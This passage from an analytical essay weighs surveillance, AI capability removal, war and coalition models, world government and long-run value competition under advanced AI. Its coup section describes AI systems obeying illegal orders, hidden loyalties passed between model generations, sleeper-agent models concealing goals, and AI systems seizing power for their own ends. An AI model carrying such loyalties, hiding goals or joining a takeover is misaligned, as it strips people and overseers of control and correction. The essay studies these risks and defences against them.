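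Defensive technology can't help where attack stays cheaper even when both sides have the best possible equipment, and Bostrom suspects this is true of nuclear weapons. Defences also have to be installed in time. Copying a software fix to a billion computers costs almost nothing, but hospitals and power stations may take years to install it. Private buyers will also spend too little on some defences. A restaurant owner who filters the air pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people the customers would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Governments could pay for such defences without restricting anyone's access or privacy.

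### Monitoring that protects privacy

Where protection is too expensive, society could try to catch attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyses the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The system would have to exist before anyone discovered how to carry out such an attack, because instructions could spread within days of the discovery. If a single attack from anywhere could kill billions, the system would also have to cover every country, and no community could opt out, even one whose members all valued privacy above safety.

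Bostrom acknowledges that a despot could use the system to crush rebellion, and that a majority could use it to impose its way of life on people who now avoid trouble by staying unnoticed. He suggests "structured transparency" as a partial remedy. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they needed. AI makes this more practical, because software can examine a recording and pass on only a warning.

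Even an accurate surveillance system would flag many innocent people. Suppose it watches eight billion people, of whom 8,000 are planning an attack, and it detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Locking up everyone this system flagged would exceed that ratio about tenfold. Further checks could clear most of the innocent people, but each check would expose more of their lives.

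Privacy-preserving monitoring also relies on encryption to keep the recordings from people who have no right to them. Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption, which protects messages and web browsing, depends on mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

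The US National Security Agency had already urged a faster move to these standards in response to the discoveries. A day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued for care in disclosing discoveries but against slowing research. She thinks nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cited her argument against slowing research, though the companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The companies also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

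Withholding the methods seems right here, because a replacement already exists and people mainly need time to install it. But secrecy works badly as a permanent solution. If a hundred laboratories found the same weakness and each had a 3% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 95%. Bostrom makes this point about any decision that many people can each take alone, even if they all mean well. Until the replacement is in place, the few people who know the weakness also have an advantage over everyone who relies on the old encryption.

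### Removing dangerous skills from AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, but only by monitoring what users ask. If it publishes the model's weights, the files that let others run the model themselves, users get both access and privacy. Safety then depends on what the model can do, because the company can no longer recall it or monitor how people use it.

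Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of small language models. These models did as well as others on unrelated subjects and withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, whereas a few dozen steps had defeated most earlier safeguards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, for example through a search tool. No defence the team tested withstood a combination of retraining and supplied information.

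The Chinese company Moonshot used a similar method for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with published weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because a model that is good at writing software is also good at finding flaws in it.

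Moonshot's stated aim was the more modest one of not publishing weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. By its own count, an open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%, so the cuts kept K3.1 Pro's score below that of a model anyone could already download. If every developer follows this rule, the least cautious one sets the limit for all of them. As Moonshot points out, open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, so removing these skills also hurts defenders.

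### Controlling a few bottlenecks

Bostrom also proposes narrower restrictions. For example, DNA-making machines could be restricted to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous material could run background checks on staff. If such rules reduced the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from a million to a thousand, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 37% to 99.9%, even if those thousand were no more trustworthy than anyone else. Amateur biologists would lose some freedom to pursue projects such as making glowing house plants, but Bostrom doubts that these are worth the risk.

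Controls of this kind, together with cheap protection, are the best available way to reconcile the three goals. Nearly all technology could stay open and private life could stay unwatched, while inspectors kept track of the few materials and machines that mass destruction requires. This gives up only the strong versions of access and privacy. But it works only if dangerous technologies depend on materials or machines that inspectors can track. If the ingredients were as common as glass and batteries and no defence existed, people would have to choose between constant surveillance and a danger that grows as more people learn the method.

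## Divided power and protection against takeover

Inspectors can keep track of dangerous machines only if somebody can stop a government that turns them away. Whoever is strong enough to stop any government may also be strong enough to conquer them all. A world of several independent powers avoids that danger, but nobody can force the powers to keep their agreements. The strong version of divided power, with no authority above the powers, is therefore safe only if the powers have their own reasons to stay at peace.

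### Why two sides that prefer peace may fight

War destroys things, so there is normally some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason rational governments fight anyway is that they hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A sheriff could keep the peace between the gunslingers, but states have no higher authority to do this for them.

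Suppose powers A and B are dividing resources worth 100 in total, of which people enjoy 10 today and 90 later. The winner of a war takes everything permanently, but the war destroys 20% of what remains. A would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, but B is growing so fast that A's chance would be only 0.3 from tomorrow on. Both sides know all this.

If A attacks today, it can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56, which leaves B with 24. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives A 66 and B 34, and B would promise it. But tomorrow B could fight for the remaining 90 and expect 0.7 × 72 = 50.4, so it will then accept nothing less. The most B can credibly offer A is today's 10 units plus the 39.6 left over tomorrow once B has its 50.4. That total of 49.6 is less than the 56 A can expect from attacking today, so A attacks.

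The general condition, from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is that peace breaks down when the rising side's prospects in war improve by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. Here B's prospects improve by 26.4, from 24 to 50.4, and peace saves only 20.

Neither side is mistaken about the other, so better intelligence or friendlier diplomacy wouldn't help. Fearon stresses that A fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a future attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But governments don't always start preventive wars. The United States had the only nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although it could see that its advantage would end.

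Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Change to the example | War now gives A | Best credible peace gives A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 49.6 | War |
| The prize is 1,000 times as large | 56,000 | 49,600 | War |
| War destroys 30% | 49 | 55.9 | Peace |
| The shift in power takes three periods, and people enjoy a tenth of what remains in each | 56 | 59.2 | Peace |
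| From tomorrow, B would win for certain and at no cost | 56 | 10 | War |

Abundance alone therefore doesn't bring peace if values are linear, meaning each further unit counts as much as the last. Suppose instead that each side wants 80 units and has no use for more. With 100 units to divide, nothing changes, because neither could win more than 80 anyway. With 100,000 units, war gives A a 70% chance of getting all it wants, while peace makes this certain. B would have no reason to break the deal tomorrow either. Peace is possible even if only one side has such modest wants, because the other can satisfy it by giving up very little.

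The last row of the table resembles a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to this race, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage over all others if it alone built superintelligence. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises. In the example, A would prefer even a war that destroyed 80% of everything, because it could expect 14 from the war and only 10 from peace. This calculation leaves out deaths, so a government that cares about its citizens' lives has much more reason to wait. Still, Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would be asking its rivals to trust a promise that nobody could enforce if the coalition gained such an advantage.

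War can also start without a long-term shift in power. Suppose two equal powers are dividing 100 and a war would destroy 20 of it. If whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7, each side can expect 56 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both sides that much. If the probability is 0.6, each expects only 48, so an even split keeps the peace. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone often causes wars, since even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. Powell adds that the cost of staying armed can make war more attractive than peace. If each side has to spend 12 on deterrence, an even split leaves it with 38, whereas a war that ends the rivalry gives each side 40 on average.

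### When allies turn on each other

With three or more powers, some of them may combine against the rest. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a ruling coalition has some power, and any part of the coalition with more than half the total can expel the others. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power, but they can't make binding promises not to start another purge later.

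Two members of unequal power are never safe together, because the stronger can expel the weaker. Three can be safe if none has more than half of the power. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

Now take four powers with strengths 11, 10, 9 and 7. The three weaker ones together have 26 of the 37 units and are safe with each other, so they expel the strongest. Other groups of three could also expel the fourth, but expelling the strongest leaves the largest shares for the rest.

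If members have nearly equal power and just over half of the total is enough for a purge, the coalitions that avoid purges have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, always one less than a power of two. "Nearly equal" means that any larger group is stronger than any smaller one, but no two groups have exactly the same strength. With exactly equal members, the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4 and 8. If members were nearly equal but a purge took more than three quarters of the power, the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, so stronger defences against purges allow coalitions of more sizes to last.

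Planning for seven world powers because of this result would be foolish. The model assumes that purges always succeed and never harm those who carry them out, whereas a country with nuclear weapons can ruin its attackers. The model is useful for explaining why three powers can hold together. Each protects the others because it might be next. This protection ends when one member becomes stronger than the other two combined. With strengths of 10, 9 and 7, that happens once the strongest grows beyond 16, and a large lead in AI could bring a much bigger gain than that.

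### One authority for the whole world

A singleton could enforce the deal that A and B cannot enforce themselves, by imposing the split of 66 to 34 and holding B to it tomorrow. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. A singleton could also end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows.

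The main danger of a singleton is that a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation. Suppose every government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. On average, a tenth of humanity would then live in tyranny, whether there was one world government or ten governments with equal populations. But the chance of everyone living in tyranny would be 10% under one world government, and only one in ten billion under ten governments that fail independently. With ten governments, there would almost always be free countries that could take in refugees, set an example or intervene. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face no such outside pressure, and that surveillance and mind control might keep it in power forever. Creating a singleton by force could also start the war it was meant to prevent. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

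### Coups that need few people

AI could make governments more likely to fail, and to fail at the same time. Rulers have always needed helpers, who must trust the ruler's promise to reward them after winning. In *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson traces constitutional government to institutions that let supporters hold a leader to such promises. Dictators also fear their helpers. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses this fear to explain why dictators often give loyalists jobs that require competence. An AI workforce could be both loyal and competent, and a ruler would not have to reward it.

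*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people, or even one, could use such a workforce to seize power in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. In one scenario, a government under military pressure hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

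The head of an AI company that has automated its research could also order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until AI systems with that loyalty controlled weapons. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy or hack other people's military robots. They might not have to defeat the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the other forces stayed out.

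This argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and nobody has carried out a coup with such AI. But researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fewer people will be needed to cause political disruption once other models match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. But shutting down a country's networks is much easier than governing the country afterwards. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages against hidden loyalties but still have work to do.

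According to one reply in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, anyone who attempts such a coup will probably make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to seize power instead.

If someone takes over the world with AI and turns out not to be a wise ruler, nobody can correct the mistake. Still, not everyone agrees that a coup would be worse than the alternative. A reader of MacAskill's *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* (2025) suggests that someone who takes over with AI might need more technical foresight and less will to dominate than past dictators. A wise ruler could then deliberately set up institutions for moral progress.

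A coup in the country that leads in AI could also grow into a world takeover, so peace between countries depends partly on the checks on power within them. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn against merging all advanced AI development into one national project. No outsider would understand the project's systems well enough to audit them, and a hidden loyalty in those systems could spread to every ministry and weapon. They acknowledge that a single project could end races between companies and better protect its models from theft, but they would accept one only if it were necessary to reduce other risks.

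### Restraining the enforcer

Treaties can keep shifts in power small enough for peace. In the example, B could hand over some of its new strength, such as part of its AI chips, so that A's chance of winning falls only to 0.4. B could then expect 43.2 from a war tomorrow, so A could keep up to 56.8, slightly more than it expects from attacking. B would also do better than the 24 it could expect from a war today. Fearon points to a precedent in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory gave its rivals something in return.

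Governments can already estimate the size of each other's data centres from satellite images. Finding out what runs inside is much harder, and nobody has shown that inspectors could do this reliably against a government that wants to deceive them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also suggests that AI might detect when leaders are lying about a treaty. Nobody has shown that this works either, and it would be of limited help, because a government can make a sincere promise and later benefit from breaking it, perhaps under a different leader.

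If rivals build the most powerful AI together, none of them falls behind. MacAskill proposes modelling such a project on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's founding agreements were temporary, which helped bring in other countries. After five years the members began to negotiate permanent agreements, which came into force four years later.

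Such a project needs no new technology, but communications satellites are an imperfect comparison because they did not enable the United States to conquer the other members. Nuclear weapons are a closer one. Davidson and colleagues mention the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada supervised the weapons' development through a joint committee. But a 1946 US law cut Britain and Canada off from most of the secrets. The members of a joint AI project could guard against this by requiring joint permission for dangerous uses and spreading the project's computers over several countries, so that a member that left would take only part of the system with it.

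Rules about who commands military AI are also possible now. Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy their AI systems from several independent developers, and no single person to control enough of the systems to stage a coup. Suppose an order needs the approval of five out of nine officials, each of whom would approve an illegal order with probability 10%. If they decide independently, such an order passes about 0.09% of the time. But if a ruler can replace them with loyalists who would each approve it with probability 70%, it passes 90% of the time. So the ruler must not be able to choose the officials alone.

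A more ambitious idea is to build AI that refuses to serve a coup. If it also refused to help its own country subjugate others, that country could credibly promise not to do so, which would solve the commitment problem. But this requires three things that nobody has shown. The AI would have to keep refusing when its owners retrain it or lie to it about what is happening. Auditors would have to rule out hidden loyalties in systems that may be more capable than the auditors' tools. Foreign rivals would have to be able to trust the result.

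In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in the model. A team that could only question the model did not find it. This is a good reason to give auditors full access, but finding one planted objective is much easier than proving that a model has none. Even a model with no hidden objective would face hard cases, such as a president and a parliament both claiming to have the law on their side.

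People can also restrain a ruler without help from machines if they act together. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) models a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. Suppose each group has 8 units and the ruler takes 3 from the first. Each group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join. The second group keeps 8 units if it does nothing and 7 if it helps, so the ruler can keep taking from the first group with the second group's support.

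The second group has reason to help if it expects to need the first group's protection later. Both must also agree on which acts are abuses. Weingast thought a constitution could create this agreement by setting public limits, such as a ban on cancelling elections, so that everyone knows when the others will resist.

This works only while rulers depend on their citizens, and AI may end that dependence. But it could still work between governments that have their own AI and armed forces. Suppose ten governments each have 10 units of military strength, and together they create a world authority with 35. The authority could defeat any three of them together but would lose to any four. It could therefore punish a member that breaks a treaty, but it could not conquer them all as long as the members agree beforehand on which acts will make them unite against it.

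Such an authority is the most promising compromise, and its basic design relies only on demonstrated capabilities. It preserves only the weak version of divided power, and it lasts only while the relative strength of the authority and its members stays stable. If the authority or one of its members could secretly become ten times as strong within a year, the others would have to notice in time to resist. The arrangement therefore depends on AI progress being slow and visible.

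## Free competition and the survival of human values

The balance between a world authority and its members could also shift without anyone cheating, because some members' values make them grow faster. Over centuries or millennia, a world of free competitors might then fill up with whatever values spread best. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive this. By goodness he means things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He assumes little about them except that they differ from power.

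### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith speaks informally, but his argument needs five premises:

1. In the long run, good things exist only if agents who care about them have a fair amount of power.
2. Competition gives power to whoever is best at gaining it, and winners use what they gain to win more.
3. Some agents can gain power by giving up something good.
4. Such agents will appear, and nobody will stop them.
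5. The world they make will contain little of value, or a great deal of suffering.

The first four imply that good things will become scarce. Carlsmith has doubts about the fifth. Competitors who build starships would have to be very intelligent, and if every mind that can think about itself is conscious, their world would at least contain a lot of consciousness. He finds it harder to believe that joy or kindness to the weak would survive. But the argument doesn't require certainty about the fifth, because a serious chance of a terrible outcome is reason enough not to let competition run unchecked.

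Carlsmith sets aside two more familiar worries. The first is that human workers can't compete with AI. He accepts this, but human values might still compete if AI works for them, much as parents can protect a child by hiring a guard stronger than they are. The second is that developers may fail to make AI pursue the goals they intend. Carlsmith asks what happens if they succeed and every value system has equally capable AI working for it. Some values could still lose because of what acting on them requires.

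### Waste that everyone regrets, and waste that someone wants

Suppose two civilisations are settling 100 galaxies. If both take their time, each ends up with 50. If both race, they burn 40% of the resources as fuel and each ends up with the equivalent of 30. Each races because the other would otherwise claim nearly all the galaxies. Each would gain 20 from a treaty against racing, so both have a strong reason to look for a way to enforce one. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind, because nobody involved wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to check.

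One of the civilisations could instead consist of what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents who want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A treaty against waste offers them nothing, since they don't regard the burning as a loss. They might accept a guaranteed region to avoid a war they could lose, but they would still burn that region, and they would keep the agreement only while it served them better than breaking it.

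Carlsmith admits that he chose locusts to make the problem as hard as possible. Nobody has to build agents like that, but he still worries because competition favours every small step towards them. A company or an AI system that starts to value growth for its own sake has a slight advantage over one that stops to enjoy the proceeds.

### Copying the winner's strategy

The main reason for optimism is that good agents can do whatever successful bad agents do and use what they gain for different ends. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states this more precisely. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much influence. That influence must also be flexible, so that the humans can decide later how to use it.

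If such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources, the humans can divide into 99 groups that each control 1%. Each group can do as well as the AI, so by symmetry the humans should end up with 99% of the influence, even if they don't yet know what kind of future they want.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, and he lists several kinds of competitor that good agents may be unable to copy.

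| Competitor | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Locusts | They burn resources that others want to keep |
| Agents without moral rules | They can lie, cheat and steal |
| Agents who don't mind doing harm | The most effective method may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny |
| Agents with nobody fragile to protect | Enemies can't threaten them with a plague, as they can threaten humans |
| Agents who don't care what their successors value | They save the cost of checking that copies and new designs share their goals |
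| Agents with persuasive values | Some ideas win converts more easily than others, whatever their merits |
| Agents who don't stop to think | They act while others are still reflecting, even if they would regret it on reflection |

Christiano had already discussed several of these, along with others. For example, 1% of agents could threaten to destroy the world unless they got half of it, and the other 99% couldn't copy that threat. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as an approximation. He adds that a majority often doesn't need to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it.

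An advantage matters more if it keeps adding up than if it happens once. Suppose an AI with 1% of all resources invests everything in the long-run future, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then invests 1 unit to the humans' 9.9, which gives it about 9% of the influence. This is a large jump from 1%, but the AI's share stays there if both sides grow equally fast afterwards. Protecting a fixed number of humans is similar, since the share of resources it takes becomes trivial as the economy grows. Checking the values of every successor is more worrying, because careful agents must spend resources on it each time they make a new one.

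### How a small advantage adds up

If one value system's annual growth rate exceeds another's by *s*, the ratio of its size to the other's is multiplied by e^(*st*) after *t* years. Suppose the faster system starts with 1% of their combined size and grows 0.1 percentage point faster a year, so *s* is 0.001. The two are equal in size when e^(*st*) reaches 99, which takes about 4,600 years because the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. After another 4,600 years, the faster system has 99% of the combined size.

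| Advantage in yearly growth | Years to parity from 1 in 100 | Years to parity from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage point | 46,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.1 percentage point | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 1,380 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 138 |

A slower-growing system gets little protection from its faster rival being rare at the start. A rival that begins ten thousand times rarer needs only three times as long to overtake it. The difference in growth rates matters far more, and in an economy of AI systems that copy themselves within hours, it could be much larger than it is between countries today.

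The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes, that both systems use the same resources in the same way (so neither has its own niche), and that nobody defends what they have. It also assumes there is room to grow. If the slower system grew 2% a year for 4,600 years, it would become nearly 4 × 10^39 times as large, which is more than any reachable supply of matter would allow. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that exponential colonisation can't continue, because every settler takes up space. Once the space is full, the faster system can grow only at the expense of the others, so the result depends on whether they can keep it out.

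### The case that competition creates values

At the second workshop on the world after AGI, in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued against the assumption that competition leaves only identical agents that ruthlessly pursue growth. He was responding to *Meditations on Moloch*, an influential essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, but his argument applies equally to Carlsmith's premises.

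Millidge starts with plankton, which exist in very many kinds even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. No single perfect kind has replaced all the others, because an organism has limited energy and getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. Each species also creates opportunities for others that eat it, infect it or live on its waste.

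The most important mechanism is what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common. The more successful a species is, the more its rivals gain from learning to exploit its weaknesses. In the growth example, suppose the faster system's advantage of 0.1 percentage point shrinks steadily as the system spreads, reaches zero at a 60% share and becomes a disadvantage beyond that. The system then settles at 60%, and the others keep 40% permanently.

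Millidge also argues that competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger at people who cheat. Societies later turned these drives into teachable ideas such as justice and duty. In his view, liberalism spread in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries partly because it let people with different beliefs work together. A society of AI systems might develop similar values for the same reasons.

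He is careful to say that this happens only under certain conditions, and he doubts that AI systems will meet all of them.

| Condition | Why cooperative values need it | Does it hold among AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any single member | Uncertain, because a leader that copies itself could outgrow all the rest together |
| Gains from cooperation | Otherwise one side's gain is the other's loss | Probably, though less so between systems that each pursue a single goal |
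| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to discourage it | Perhaps not, if systems can read each other's code and thoughts |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Yes, unless a system can easily take on a new identity |
| Good communication | Partners have to agree on terms | Yes, and far better than among humans |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules such as "do not steal" because they can't calculate every case | Less and less, as systems get better at calculating when stealing pays |

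The condition about memory can be checked with the earlier example of two governments, which score 3 each if both spend on their citizens and 2 each if both divert the money to military AI. A government that diverts alone gains 1 point in that round. If its rival then diverts in every later round, the first government loses 1 point in each of them. Cooperating therefore scores at least as well as diverting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. AI systems that last indefinitely and forget nothing would easily meet that threshold.

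So AI systems may well cooperate with each other, perhaps better than people do, but that doesn't mean they will cooperate with humans, who would be slower and weaker than any of them and might have little to offer. Commenters on the published talk pointed out that humans developed cooperation among people of similar power and have treated other animals much worse. Millidge conceded that successful cooperation doesn't have to include humans or match what people consider good. Similarly, frequency-dependent selection can preserve many strategies without preserving any that a human would care about. For example, the slower systems' 40% could all belong to AI systems with nothing resembling joy.

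Another commenter distinguished between caring about a friend and acting friendly because it is useful. An agent that only acts friendly will drop its partner as soon as the friendship stops being useful. Humans evolved to care about their friends because evolution couldn't specify the best behaviour for every situation in advance, but a capable AI could work out much of that for itself. The human example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people approve of the values that competition gave them, and creatures with quite different drives would probably approve of theirs.

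Millidge's argument refutes the claim that competition must end in uniformity, and it makes Carlsmith's fifth premise less certain. Human values might survive, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they will. Millidge suggests giving as many AI systems as possible decent, overlapping values, so that they can band together against a dangerous minority. This would also restrict competition, although a coalition would enforce the restriction instead of a single ruler.

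### Territory that nobody can take

Selection between value systems would mostly stop if each held territory that the others couldn't conquer. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) models the race for space before that point and argues that selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, whatever their civilisation originally wanted. In his model, settlers who pause to enjoy a star fall behind, leaving only those whose methods give the highest sustainable speed at the front. Hanson noted when he announced the paper that this depends on nobody being able to enforce property rights in unclaimed territory.

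The effect of selection also depends on how many stops settlers make. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's settlers make short trips, so selection acts over many generations. Direct flights to distant galaxies would involve very few generations. If a strategy gains 0.1% on its rivals in each generation, its odds improve about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations but by only 0.2% over two.

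Good agents could also expand as fast as anyone and turn their galaxies to better uses once there were no more to reach. That point will come, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Instructions for what to do later would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be ten light years behind after a journey of 10 billion light years. But this works only if the probe still follows the instructions when it arrives, a problem locusts wouldn't have.

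After settlement, the outcome of competition depends on the offence–defence balance between galaxies. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart, with each fully settled and about equally strong. An attacker with a laser sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moves unpredictably is hard to hit. A missile can correct its course, but at 90% of the speed of light it arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives the defenders time to prepare. Millidge concludes that a conqueror would use up more resources than the conquered galaxy was worth, except when attackers are driven by hatred or the target is a young civilisation that isn't ready to defend itself.

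In the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, which would mean that leaving locusts alone loses only about 20% of the future's value on average. The estimate is a personal judgement backed by a short argument. Even if it is right, the 20% counts only what locusts would take by conquest, and they could also claim more than their share in the initial race. The same commenter treated vacuum decay separately and guessed that there is a 40% chance that someone could cause it. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, however well defended.

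A civilisation with secure borders could still lose its values to its own fastest-growing members, because selection would continue inside it. Millidge compares this danger within a large group of cooperating minds to cancer, in which some cells start to reproduce for their own benefit.

### The price of restraint

Hanson doubts that anyone should try to prevent this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he distinguishes two ways in which values could stop changing. A central power could impose its own values permanently, or open competition could gradually select the fittest. He thinks a central power would freeze values much sooner, and that an organisation strong enough to limit competition, even to allow calm reflection, could also take over. He also suspects that many people want such limits because they are sure that present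 values are best and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

He is right that a ruler who protects today's values from all competition would also protect today's mistakes. But letting values change is a good policy only if the changes depend at least partly on the merits of the values. Christiano is fairly relaxed about future generations disagreeing with him, because his own values came from earlier generations that also gave way. He would be much less relaxed if somebody had used a computer to search through every possible argument until one worked on people. A higher growth rate is even weaker evidence that a value deserves to win.

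Doing nothing also affects which values survive. Hanson (2008) himself argues that the kind of descendants who fill space will depend on how strongly they coordinate at a crucial time. If they don't coordinate, selection will determine the outcome.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least from locusts. That could mean forbidding people to create such agents, or limiting reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government with this power could turn it on its rivals, and could end useful experiments along with dangerous ones.

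Free competition and good values coexist now, but the combination is unstable. Because they can coexist, remedies milder than banning whole value systems are possible. In the growth model, a yearly levy of 0.1% on the faster-growing system's holdings cancels an advantage of 0.1 percentage point in annual growth. The levy could apply to conduct, such as burning resources to expand, so that officials wouldn't have to judge anyone's beliefs. There may also be time to wait for evidence. With that advantage, a system that starts with 1% of total holdings has only 2.7% after a thousand years, although with an advantage of 10 percentage points it reaches that share in ten years.

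A limited world authority, strong enough to punish one member but too weak to conquer them all, could collect such a levy on Earth. Collecting it in space is harder, because nobody can catch a probe that left at nearly the speed of light. Inspectors would have to examine probes before launch, and the settlers would have to agree in advance on who may claim what. Everyone would then need permission to leave, including people whose values threaten nobody, and whoever controlled the launch sites would have a power that others might never be able to take back.

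## Material abundance and the need for human work

Carlsmith assumes that human workers can't compete with AI, and asks only whether human values could compete if AI worked on their behalf. But many people who want humans to keep a role in the world care about the work itself. They may mean that production should need humans, or that humans should have purposes worth their effort, and either is possible without the other. A retired chess player may have plenty to do without making anything that anyone needs. A conscript digging a necessary trench may see no purpose of his own in it. Abundance threatens the need for human work far more directly than it threatens purpose.

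### What an hour of human work is worth

Ines, the teacher whom several communities wanted, could charge no more for her lessons than an AI tutor would cost, and the same limit applies to other work. If ten cents of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, a human bookkeeper can't charge more than ten cents for it. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work costs $20, including the robot, the plumber can charge up to $20. Wages can stay above the cost of replacement only if buyers want a human, as a couple may want a human singer at their wedding.

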